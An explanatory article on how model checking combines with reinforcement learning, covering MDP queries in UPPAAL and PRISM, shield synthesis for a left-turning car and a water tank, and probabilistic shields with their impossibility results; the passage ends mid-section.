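# Model checking and reinforcement learning: safety shields compared with checks made before training

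## What are model checking and reinforcement learning, and where do they meet?

Model checking is an automatic method for proving or refuting statements about a formal model of a system. Engineers apply it to systems such as communication protocols and real-time controllers, where a rare sequence of events can make a design fail even after it has passed all its tests. Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers used it to build the Go program AlphaGo and have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare.

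Model checking gives proofs, but only about a model that somebody has built, and the computation a proof needs can grow steeply with the size of the model. Reinforcement learning works in large and poorly understood environments but offers no guarantees. A well-known way to combine them is the shield, a component that is computed from a model and stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. Model checking can also be used before any learning starts, to check the description of the environment and the reward.

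### A car that turns left

A self-driving car stands at an intersection and wants to turn left while another car approaches from the opposite direction. (The scene is a much reduced version of one that Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used for experiments.) At each step the car can wait or turn. What follows depends on where the other car is, and partly on chance. With invented probabilities, the whole situation fits in a table:

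| Other car | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| far | wait | near |
| far | turn | turn completed (0.98) or crash (0.02) |
| near | wait | passed (0.9) or still near (0.1) |
| near | turn | turn completed (0.6) or crash (0.4) |
| passed | wait | passed |
| passed | turn | turn completed |

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. Labels mark the states that matter for a property. Here the states are *far*, *near*, *passed*, *done* and *crash*, the car starts in *far*, and the table is the transition function. The next state depends only on the current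 state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, such as "turn at once" or "wait until the other car has passed". The reward determines which policy the agent learns to prefer. If a completed turn earns 10 points, a crash loses 50 and each step of waiting loses 1, turning at once earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 points on average. Waiting earns about 7.9, because the agent waits 2.1 steps on average before it gets its 10 points. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore learn to turn in front of the other car and will crash in one attempt out of fifty. Raising the crash penalty to 100 makes waiting slightly better, at 7.9 points against 7.8, but the learning algorithm runs equally well with either penalty.

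The agent does not start out with the table. It has to explore, trying actions to see what they lead to, and only gradually can it exploit what it has found. It learns that turning in front of a nearby car is a bad idea by doing it, perhaps many times, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that penalties do not guarantee safety even later on, because an agent that always takes the action it currently believes is best may still choose an unsafe one.

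### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker needs a formal model and a formal property. Users write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Somewhat simplified, the checker returns one of three results: the property holds, the property fails, or the computation ran out of time or memory (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). If the software has no bugs, the first two results are certain for the model.

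In the notation of the model checker UPPAAL, the safety requirement for the left turn is

`A[] !crash`

which reads: "on every path, in every state, there is no crash." UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines `A` as "for all paths" and `[]` as "for all states in the path"; the exclamation mark means "not". This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, and any violation of it shows after finitely many steps. In the example the property fails. UPPAAL can produce a counterexample, a path that ends in the violation, and here the shortest one has a single step: the other car is far, the car turns, and they collide.

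A property of the form "there is a path" looks like this:

`E<> done`

The query `E<> done` means "there is a path on which, in some state, the turn is complete." It holds, and the path that proves it is called a witness. Such queries are easy to misread because `E<>` tests only the state at the end of the path, not the states before it. If the model allowed a damaged car to drive on after a collision, `E<> (done && !crash)` could hold on a path with a collision in the middle. The query `E[] !crash`, "there is a path on which no state is a crash", excludes collisions along the way, but a car that never leaves the stop line also satisfies it.

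None of these queries distinguishes a risk of 2% from one of 40%. For that one needs a probabilistic model checker. In the notation of PRISM's *Property Specification*, one can write

`Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]`

where `F` stands for "eventually". Read aloud: "what is the highest probability, over all policies, that the car eventually crashes?" The tool answers by solving one equation per state. Write x for the highest crash probability from a given state. From *passed* it is 0. From the other two states the worst-case driver picks the more dangerous action:

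x(near) = max(0.4, 0.1 · x(near) + 0.9 · 0)

x(far) = max(0.02, x(near))

The solution is 0.4 for both states, which is the crash probability under the worst policy: waiting until the other car is near and then turning. Replacing `max` with `min` gives 0, since a car that waits patiently never crashes. PRISM also accepts yes-or-no versions such as `P<0.1 [ F "crash" ]`. On an MDP, this property holds only if the crash probability is below 0.1 under every possible policy, so it fails in the example even though some policies meet the bound.

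### Checking, synthesis and sampling

The failure of `A[] !crash` is not very informative in itself. The query covers everything the car could do, including things no sensible driver would do. Often the more useful task is to find a way of acting that makes the property true. This is synthesis, and in UPPAAL it takes one extra word:

`control: A[] !crash`

The model is now a game between the car and its environment. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* describes two possible results: a strategy (UPPAAL's word for a policy) that keeps the property true whatever the environment does, or the answer that no such strategy exists. A strategy does exist for the left turn. It allows only waiting while the other car is far or near, and either action once the other car has passed. The strategy is permissive, meaning that it allows every safe choice, so the car could wait forever. No strategy can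 keep the property true and also guarantee a completed turn, because the other car could stay *near* indefinitely. Under the probabilities in the table, the chance of that is zero, but this kind of game ignores probabilities.

Checking and synthesis are less distinct with probabilistic model checkers. Volk and colleagues explain that these tools can return both the value they compute and the policy that attains it.

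The methods described so far are exhaustive, meaning that the answer covers all behaviour of the model, and UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* equates such a result with a mathematically rigorous proof. The tool can process large sets of states together instead of one by one, but big models can still exceed the available memory. Statistical model checking gives an estimate instead of a proof. It runs random simulations of the model and estimates the probability of a property from the share of runs that satisfy it. For example, the query `Pr[<=100](<> crash)`, in the form given in UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, estimates the probability of a crash within 100 time units and returns a confidence interval. Simulation can never give complete confidence, as *Statistical Model Checking for Priced Timed Automata* (2012) acknowledges, but users can limit the probability of a wrong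 answer.

UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* gives a general bound on the number of runs needed, N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and α is the risk that the true value lies outside the interval. With both at 0.05, the bound is 738 runs. UPPAAL's own method stops as soon as it has enough data, which takes at most 411 runs and can take as few as 72 when the event is rare. However, a margin of 0.05 is too wide to distinguish a rare event from one that never happens. The policy "turn at once", for example, crashes with probability 0.02, and 72 runs of it would show no crash about 23% of the time. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the general bound to over 18,000 runs.

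A simulation also has to pick an action at every step. Where the model leaves the choice open, UPPAAL picks at random with equal odds, as Gu notes. A car that chooses this way crashes with a probability of about 0.12, but the designer can infer little from that figure about the minimum probability of 0 or the maximum of 0.4. Statistical model checking is therefore most useful once a policy specifies which action to take.

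Three tools recur in this literature. UPPAAL, from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, analyses real-time systems modelled as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. PRISM builds and analyses models of systems with random behaviour, including MDPs. Storm does the same kind of probabilistic analysis. Hensel and colleagues designed it to be fast and easy to extend, and its Python interface lets other researchers use its algorithms in their own software.

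### Four meeting points

Model checking can enter the life of a learning agent at four moments:

| When | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | environment model, reward, and properties they ought to have | yes or no, or a probability; often a path that exposes the fault |
| During training | environment model and a safety property | a shield, which limits the agent to safe actions in each state |
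| After training | environment model, trained policy and a property | a verdict on this policy, or the probability that it satisfies the property |
| In operation | the shield, the current state and, in some designs, the action the agent has chosen | a list of safe actions, or a safe action in place of an unsafe one |

For the left turn, a check before training can establish whether a safe way to complete the turn exists. If a parked truck blocked the side road, the agent could not learn to complete the turn. The check can also reveal that a penalty of 50 gives the reckless policy the higher reward. During training, a shield that allows no risk removes the option to turn until the other car has passed, and the agent learns from the remaining actions.

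After training, the policy is fixed, so every choice in the MDP is settled and the result is a random process called the induced Markov chain. For "turn at once", this chain has a single step, which leads to *done* with probability 0.98 and to *crash* with probability 0.02. The crash probability for this policy is therefore 0.02, whereas before training the model gave only a range from 0 to 0.4. The shield can stay on in operation. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields as working during both learning and deployment, and they stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model.

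That qualification matters if, for example, the table wrongly lists turning in front of a distant car as free of risk. A shield computed from the table will permit the early turn, both in training and on the road, and a check of the finished policy against the same table will give a crash probability of zero. These three later uses share the mistake, so they cannot correct one another. A check before training examines the model itself, but it finds an error only if somebody states a property that the faulty model violates or has a more accurate model for comparison.

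A shield misses errors in the reward for a different reason, which is that it enforces only safety. If the reward had the wrong sign and gave the car a point for every step of waiting, a shielded car would learn to wait at the line forever, and the shield would not intervene because waiting is safe.

Gu writes that most studies combining model checking with reinforcement learning focus on safety, for example by using shields. According to Gu, analysing the model before training is highly beneficial, but most studies neglect it. Gu also says that common software platforms for reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI Gymnasium, emphasise algorithms and training performance and neglect the correctness of models and reward functions.

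These claims still need testing, because Gu supports them only with a short review of related work, mostly on driving and motion planning, and not with a survey or a count of papers. Gu calls the paper's pre-training analysis and its reward automata (state machines that set the reward according to what has happened so far) "the first attempts", but also describes the automata as similar to the reward machines of earlier literature. Some of the supposedly missing work may therefore exist under other names. Even if Gu is right about the proportions, a neglected use of model checking is worth taking up only if it finds errors that matter and takes no more effort than developers will accept.

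## How does a shield keep a learning agent safe?

In the left turn, the danger is a single step away, but danger is often further off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, while everything still looks normal. A shield therefore has to keep the agent out of accidents and also out of every state from which an accident is unavoidable. The main work in building a shield is finding those states before the agent starts to learn.

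### Where shields came from

Engineers supervised unreliable controllers long before they shielded learning agents. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces shielding back to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one. Könighofer and colleagues also relate shielding to supervisory control theory, the study of how a high-level controller can disable some actions of lower-level ones.

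The direct predecessors of shields in reinforcement learning restricted the agent in advance. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, considered tasks in which the designer knows the safety rules but not the reward. They first computed a permissive strategy, which allows several actions in each state, and then let the agent learn which of these actions earned the most reward. In one example, two robots take turns moving on a grid. The learning robot must never collide with the other, and it learns by trial that it earns a reward whenever the two stand diagonally to each other.

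For safety properties, this restriction in principle leaves the best safe policy available to the agent, because there is always a maximally permissive strategy, one that includes every safe way of acting. Requirements that something good must eventually happen are harder to handle. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 points for every step it stays where it is but must eventually move. Any finite delay is acceptable, and a longer one always earns more. A plain list of allowed actions cannot express this, since an agent that may stay at every step may also stay forever.

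*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) takes the same approach to environments with known probabilities. A robot has to cross a grid while a janitor moves around at random, and it learns the penalty for each movement only by moving. A policy is safe if the probability of a bad event stays below a bound, so whether an action is acceptable in one state can depend on the actions chosen in others. In one example, the bound is 0.3, and two actions in different states are each acceptable alone, but a policy that uses both reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. A table that allows both actions is therefore unsafe, but removing either one also removes a safe policy. Junges and colleagues therefore computed one safe set of policies, let the agent learn within it, excluded the result and computed another set. This problem doesn't arise if the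 shield allows no risk, because any combination of risk-free actions is also risk-free.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to protect circuits that were too complex to verify, or whose source code the user could not see. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain timers, sensors and elaborate rules for traffic flow, but only three properties are critical: the two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before the green light switches from one road to the other. The shield is a small component attached to the controller's output that corrects a forbidden signal in the same time step. It can be built without knowing how the controller works. For these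 properties, their tool produced a shield within a fraction of a second, and its behaviour can be described with three states.

They also set the two requirements that later work adopted. The combined system must satisfy the properties (correctness), and the shield must leave the design alone unless a correction is necessary (minimum interference). Without the second requirement, a circuit that kept both roads on red permanently would count as a valid shield.

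Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the controller with a learning agent. Comparing their method with Wen's and Junges's, they point out that the amount of computation needed to build the shield depends only on the safety specification and a very abstract model of the environment, which can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. The shield also does not use the inner workings of the learning algorithm, so the agent can be a neural network. Könighofer and colleagues date the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018, when the conference version of Alshiekh's paper appeared.

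### Building a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve. It should save energy, but nobody has told it how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The designer does know the following:

- With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. With the valve closed, nothing flows in.
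- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whatever the valve does.

The safety specification has four parts, written in linear temporal logic. `G` means "at every step" and `X` means "at the next step", so `XX` means "at the step after next".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G(level > 0)` | the tank never runs dry |
| `G(level < 100)` | the tank never overflows |
| `G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)` | once closed, the valve stays closed for at least three seconds |
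| `G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)` | once opened, the valve stays open for at least three seconds |

The last two rules limit wear on the valve. They also make the task hard, because an agent that switches the valve at the wrong moment must wait three seconds before switching it back.

A program translates the specification into a safety automaton, a state machine that reads the agent's actions and the observed water levels and moves to an error state as soon as they break a rule. Every safety property can be translated this way. The automaton for the tank has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has stayed that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. It moves to the error state if the level is below 1 litre or above 99 litres.

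A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. It has 100 states, one for each litre. Given the flow rates, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 while it is closed. The abstraction omits the heater because energy use does not affect safety, and it uses ranges for the changes in level, without probabilities.

The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it must include everything the real environment can do, because leaving out something that does occur would harm safety. It can include extra behavior without harming safety, such as an outflow of exactly zero for three seconds, which might never occur in a real household.

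The next step combines the two automata into a game. It has 100 × 6 = 600 states that are pairs, such as "93 litres, valve closed for at least three seconds". Two special states bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. One is the error state, for runs that break the specification. The other, which they call the "paradise state", is for runs in which the water does something that the abstraction rules out.

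This combination is a safety game, like the one between the car and its environment in the left turn. The agent sets the valve, and the environment picks any change in water level that the abstraction allows. The environment wins if the play ever reaches the error state; otherwise the agent wins. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the computation covers the worst case.

A state is dangerous if the environment can force an accident from it, whatever the agent does. Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard algorithm for finding these states, which works backwards from the unsafe states. At each step, it adds every state in which each available action could lead, depending on the environment's response, to a state already in the set. It stops when there are no new states to add, which is called a fixed point. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

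The calculation for the tank is short enough to do by hand in whole litres. If the valve is closed and has to stay closed for one more second, a level of 1 litre is dangerous, because the level may drop to 0 and opening the valve would break the three-second rule. If the valve is open and has to stay open for one more second, 98 and 99 litres are dangerous, because 2 more litres would take the level past 99.

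The search then goes back another second. If the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, the state is dangerous at 1 or 2 litres, and if it must stay open for two more seconds, the state is dangerous from 96 litres upwards. The search ends here because, when the valve is free to change, the agent can always stay safe by opening it when the tank is nearly empty and closing it when the tank is nearly full. In all, nine states between 1 and 99 litres are dangerous, which fits the remark by Alshiekh and colleagues that most of the game's states are winning and a few are not.

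The states that remain make up the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.

**The table of allowed actions.** An action is safe if every possible response of the environment leaves the play inside the winning region. For the tank, this gives the following limits:

| Valve | Open (or keep open) | Close (or keep closed) |
|---|---|---|
| closed for at least three seconds | up to 93 litres | from 2 litres |
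| open for at least three seconds | up to 97 litres | from 4 litres |
| changed less than three seconds ago | only if already open | only if already closed |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4, and the other two can be derived in the same way. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. At 2 litres per second with no outflow, that adds 6 litres, and 99 − 6 = 93. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank could hold 96 litres one second later with two seconds of inflow left, which is one of the dangerous states.

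The lower limit is 4 litres because closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which up to 3 litres can drain away, and the tank must still hold at least 1 litre. The conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues includes the part of the game in which the agent closes the valve at 3 litres. The level can fall to 2, then to 1, and reach the error state in the next second. It could also stay at 3 the whole time, but the agent cannot rely on that.

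For some tasks, no shield exists. If the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds instead of three, opening it could add 100 litres, which would be unsafe whatever the tank's level, and keeping it closed would let the tank run dry. The winning region would therefore be empty. Könighofer and colleagues write that the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

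### Before or after the agent's choice

The same table can be used in two places. In pre-shielding (Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive"), the shield looks up the current state before the agent decides and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. With 95 litres in the tank and a valve that has been closed for a while, the list contains only "close". With 50 litres, it contains both actions, so the shield doesn't affect the choice.

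In post-shielding (originally "post-posed"), the agent chooses first. If the action is in the table, the shield passes it on unchanged. If the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield sends "close" to the valve instead. When there are several safe replacements, the basic construction fixes one in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the result closer to what the agent would have done.

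Whether pre-shielding or post-shielding is more practical depends on the learning algorithm. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that do, and that pre-shielding can be hard to integrate without one. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one already trained without a shield, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

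In both versions, the shield must track more than the water level. Whether the agent may close the valve at 50 litres depends on when it last opened the valve, so the shield updates its record after each step, using the action that was carried out.

A designer might hope to remove the shield once the agent has learned to behave. With post-shielding, this is unsafe. If the agent receives the reward of the replacement action as though it had chosen that action itself, it has no reason to stop asking for the unsafe one. One can punish it for each correction, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even then unsafe actions may remain in the final policy. They therefore keep the shield in place after training. (How the corrections affect the speed and outcome of learning is a separate matter.)

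### Why the guarantees hold

The argument for correctness is an induction over time steps. The agent starts in the winning region, which the algorithm constructs so that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the play inside the region for every response of the environment. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also in the region, and so is every state after it. No state in the region violates the specification, so no violation ever occurs, and the shield always has an action to offer. The argument does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it applies to the first random attempts as well as to the final policy.

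A shield's guarantee is stronger than a good test record. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages with a drone that shared its airspace with a second drone. They modelled the second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee covers anything it could do within the rules of the model, including manoeuvres that never came up in training. The shielded agent had no collisions, while the unshielded agent had many before it learned to avoid them. The proof implies that the shielded agent will not collide, so its record mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

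The shield's interference is also minimal, because the shield has to be safe for every tank that fits the abstraction and the observations so far. Suppose it forbids the agent to open the valve at 94 litres, although this particular tank would not have overflowed. In another tank with exactly the same readings so far, 2 litres per second could flow in for three seconds while nobody draws any water. Opening the valve in that tank brings some probability of an overflow, which no later action can remove without breaking the three-second rule. The shield has the same information about both tanks, so it must forbid the action in both.

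Alshiekh and colleagues prove in general that no shield correct for every environment matching the abstraction can allow an action that theirs blocks. For any abstraction, they construct an environment in which everything the abstraction allows has a positive probability. Any action their shield blocks would carry a real risk in that environment.

However, "minimal" is relative to the abstraction. If the actual tank's inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the agent could safely open the valve at up to 96 litres, and the shield would block it unnecessarily at 94, 95 and 96. A more precise abstraction would let the agent open the valve at those levels, but the designer would have to be sure of the lower flow rate.

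### When the environment leaves the model

An error in the other direction is more serious. Suppose the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, and the designer has entered 2. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. Three seconds later there could be 102 litres in a tank that holds 100. The correctness proof is still logically valid, but it relies on the false premise that the water behaves as the abstraction describes.

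A rise of 3 litres in one second is impossible in the abstraction, so if it happens, the game moves to the paradise state, where the agent counts as having won. Alshiekh and colleagues need this convention because otherwise the environment could win by doing something the abstraction rules out. But once the agent has won, every action counts as safe, so a shield built exactly to the definition would stop blocking actions just when the environment had turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

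The system can reach the paradise state only if the abstraction is faulty, so a designer could make reaching it trigger an alarm or an emergency routine. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback strategy for the related case in which the system is outside the winning region. The fallback could be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or a rule that allows only the safest action available, but neither restores the original guarantee.

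Some sensor errors give no warning. If the sensor reads 90 litres when the tank contains 98, all the readings may look normal, and the shield will let the agent open the valve. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield can prevent a system from reaching a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Experiments in simulators tend to avoid this problem. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the learning agent only the screen images, while the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shielded agent never violated the two rules they had set, but a real submarine would have to measure these quantities, and the measurements could be wrong. In their grid worlds, the abstraction was precise,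 so no error could arise from a mismatch between model and environment.

More recent software makes the model easier to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a PRISM model from a grid-world environment with a single call, so users need not write or even read the model. In one demonstration, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary, and the shield allows no risk. Generating the model saves work and removes the danger of copying the rules incorrectly. However, it does not detect differences between the simulator and the world in which the agent will later operate, and a user who never reads the model is less likely to notice them.

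Existing shielding methods assume that the abstraction is fixed and correct, which *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* identifies as a key limitation. When the environment breaks the assumptions, a shield may fail to keep the agent safe, and it may also block harmless behaviour or prevent the agent from ever completing its task. The paper proposes changing the assumptions themselves and reporting in readable form which ones the method has weakened and why. This is more flexible than a fixed model, although evidence that an assumption is wrong may come only with the first accident.

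An absolute guarantee can be unattainable even when the model is correct, because the game does not account for probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues mention sensors that rarely fail and aircraft that behave very irregularly. In the left-turn example, if the table included a one-in-a-million chance per step that a lorry hits the waiting car from behind, neither waiting nor turning would be free of risk. The starting state would then be dangerous and no absolute shield would exist, even though waiting would still be far safer than turning in front of the other car.

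## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random?

Even where an absolute shield exists, it may block nearly everything, because it treats a one-in-a-million collision like a likely one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) tests an absolute shield on a corridor of 15 cells with slippery patches and a pit. The shield allowed 2% of the actions proposed by an agent that optimized only for reward.

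A probabilistic shield allows actions as long as the risk of a bad event stays acceptably low. Könighofer and colleagues present it as a compromise between assuming that parts such as sensors never fail, which is too optimistic, and assuming that they always fail, which is too pessimistic to be useful.

The risk usually has to be measured over a limited period. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per step has about a 0.002% chance of happening over 20 steps, but is practically certain over an unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often count only a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

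### Measuring the risk of an action

The calculation starts from the minimum probability of reaching a bad state, written V(s) for a state s. This is the result of the `Pmin` query in PRISM. V(s) is 1 if s is itself a bad state. For any other state,

V(s) = min over actions a of R(s, a), where R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. R(s, a), the risk of the action, is the probability of a bad event if the agent takes a in s and acts as safely as possible from then on.

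In the left turn with the one-in-a-million lorry, waiting for the other car to pass has a risk of about 0.000002, and turning at once has a risk of 0.02.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · R(s, a) ≤ V(s)

The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield stricter. With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it may take actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. In the left turn, δ would have to be about 0.0001 for the shield to allow the car to turn immediately.

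The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous. A fixed threshold would block them all, whereas this rule always allows the safest action. In tests with the arcade game Pac-Man and with warehouse robots, Jansen and colleagues recorded fewer safety violations with the shield than without it.

However, the rule does not limit the overall probability of a bad event, and it can allow actions that are too risky or block acceptable ones. Suppose the designer will accept a probability of 0.1 and sets δ to 0.5. If the safest action in a state has a risk of 0.1 and another has 0.2, the shield allows both, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a single action can break the limit. If the safest action has no risk and another has 0.1, the shield blocks the second action, although its risk is acceptable. Heck and colleagues prove that both errors can occur for every δ and every limit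 strictly between 0 and 1.

The second error is hard to avoid by tuning. Wherever a risk-free action exists, any δ above zero rules out all the risky ones, so the shield is as strict as an absolute shield. This happened in all of Heck and colleagues' benchmarks. They also tested a variant that uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. It avoids this problem but still does not guarantee any limit.

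### When small risks add up

A more direct rule compares an action's risk with the limit itself. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, once the agent has taken it, the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps is at most the limit ε. They illustrate the rule's drawback with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A has no risk, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps should not exceed 0.1.

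| Number of times the agent chooses B | Probability of reaching a bad state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 |

The agent can therefore choose B once without exceeding the limit. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could still choose A at the other three, which would keep the total risk at 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield allows B at the second step for the same reason, and again at the third and fourth. Each calculation is correct if the agent chooses A from the next step onwards. But an agent that chooses B at every step has a total risk of 0.344, more than three times the limit.

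Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The shield could forbid B altogether, which works in this example but in other cases can block every action even though safe policies exist. Or it could allow B only if the agent has not chosen it before. They reject this too, because such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict the agent based on risks it has already survived.

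The limit applies to the whole run as seen from the start, so a shield meant to keep it has to count the risk from the first step, even though an agent at the second step no longer faces that risk. Choosing B a second time adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the original 0.1. If an operator sent out 1,000 drones that each chose B twice, about 190 would crash, compared with about 100 if each chose it only once.

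The shield therefore needs memory. B is acceptable at the second step if the agent chose A at the first, but not if it chose B. The agent is in the same state in both cases, so a table with one list of allowed actions per state cannot distinguish them. Junges and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2015, when two actions in different states were each acceptable alone but not together.

The simpler rule can still be useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. They looked 20 steps ahead and set ε to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The drone crashed fewer times during training when ε was lower. With ε at 0, it learned to fly all the way round a building. The two higher values let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. So ε controls how cautious the agent is, but setting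 it to 0.05 doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of flights end in a crash.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

Memory solves the four-step example, at least for an agent that does not choose at random. Heck and colleagues prove that it does not solve the problem in general. They take the two requirements for absolute shields, correctness and minimum interference, and restate them for a probability limit:

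- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of reaching a bad state with the shield in place is at most the limit.
- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's own policy already respects the limit, the shield never changes any of its choices.

An absolute shield meets both requirements when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can meet both, however much memory it has.

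The proof uses a model with two branches. (The rooms are added here to make it easier to follow.) Chance sends the agent into a left room or a right room, each with probability 0.5. Both rooms offer a harmless action and a fatal one, which is certain to lead to the bad state. The limit is 0.5. An agent that does not randomise has four possible policies:

| In the left room | In the right room | Probability of the bad state | Within the limit? |
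|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. A shield that blocks this action also interferes with an agent that would have chosen the harmless action in the right room. That agent's policy is within the limit, so the shield is not permissive.

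If the shield allows the fatal action on the left, it must block the fatal action on the right. Otherwise an agent that chooses the fatal action in both rooms would be certain to reach the bad state. But blocking it on the right also interferes with an agent that chooses the harmless action on the left and the fatal one on the right, and this policy is within the limit. The shield fails one of the requirements in either case.

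Whether the agent stays within the limit depends on what it would do in both rooms, but the shield only receives information about one of them. A better memory does not help, because the agent has never been in the other room. With a limit of zero, the shield does not need information about the other room, because the fatal action in either room is enough to exceed the limit.

The result also holds for limits other than 0.5. For a limit of 0.1, one can add a first step that leads to the two rooms with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends the run harmlessly. The overall risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk inside the rooms is at most 0.5. Heck and colleagues use a similar random step to cover all other limits.

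The theorem shows only that such environments exist. It also applies only to shields that decide from the history and the agent's current choice. Someone with the complete policy could calculate its risk, but the policy keeps changing during training.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The shield lacks information about the other branches, so it has to rely on an assumption about how the agent acts there. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent acts as safely as possible, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it acts as dangerously as possible.

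The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has incurred:

incurred risk = Σ (probability of getting this far) × (R(s, a) − V(s))

The sum covers all steps so far, including the one the agent is about to take. Each step adds the difference in risk between the chosen action and the safest one, multiplied by the probability that the agent would reach that point. If the agent chooses at random, R is the average over its possible actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus V at the starting state. Once the total reaches that amount, the agent may take only the safest actions.

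This gives the right result in the four-step example. The first B uses up the allowance of 0.1, and a second B would add 0.09, so the shield blocks it. It fails in the two rooms. The fatal actions on the left and right each add 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield never intervenes, and an agent that always chooses the fatal action reaches the bad state with certainty.

The optimistic shield therefore allows every safe policy, but it does not guarantee the limit. It guarantees only that the choices on the path so far are always compatible with some safe policy.

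The pessimistic shield instead gives the agent credit for each choice that is safer than the most dangerous one. It allows risky actions once there is enough credit to keep the total within the limit even if the agent chooses the most dangerous action everywhere else. This does guarantee that the limit is met. In the two rooms, however, the agent has no chance to earn credit before its only decision, so the shield allows only the harmless action. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed practically the same actions as an absolute one.

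### Choosing which risks to allow

As a middle option, a shield could allow the fatal action in one of the two rooms and forbid it in the other. Such a shield stays within the limit, but allowing anything more would exceed it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, and that it is always at least as permissive as the pessimistic shield.

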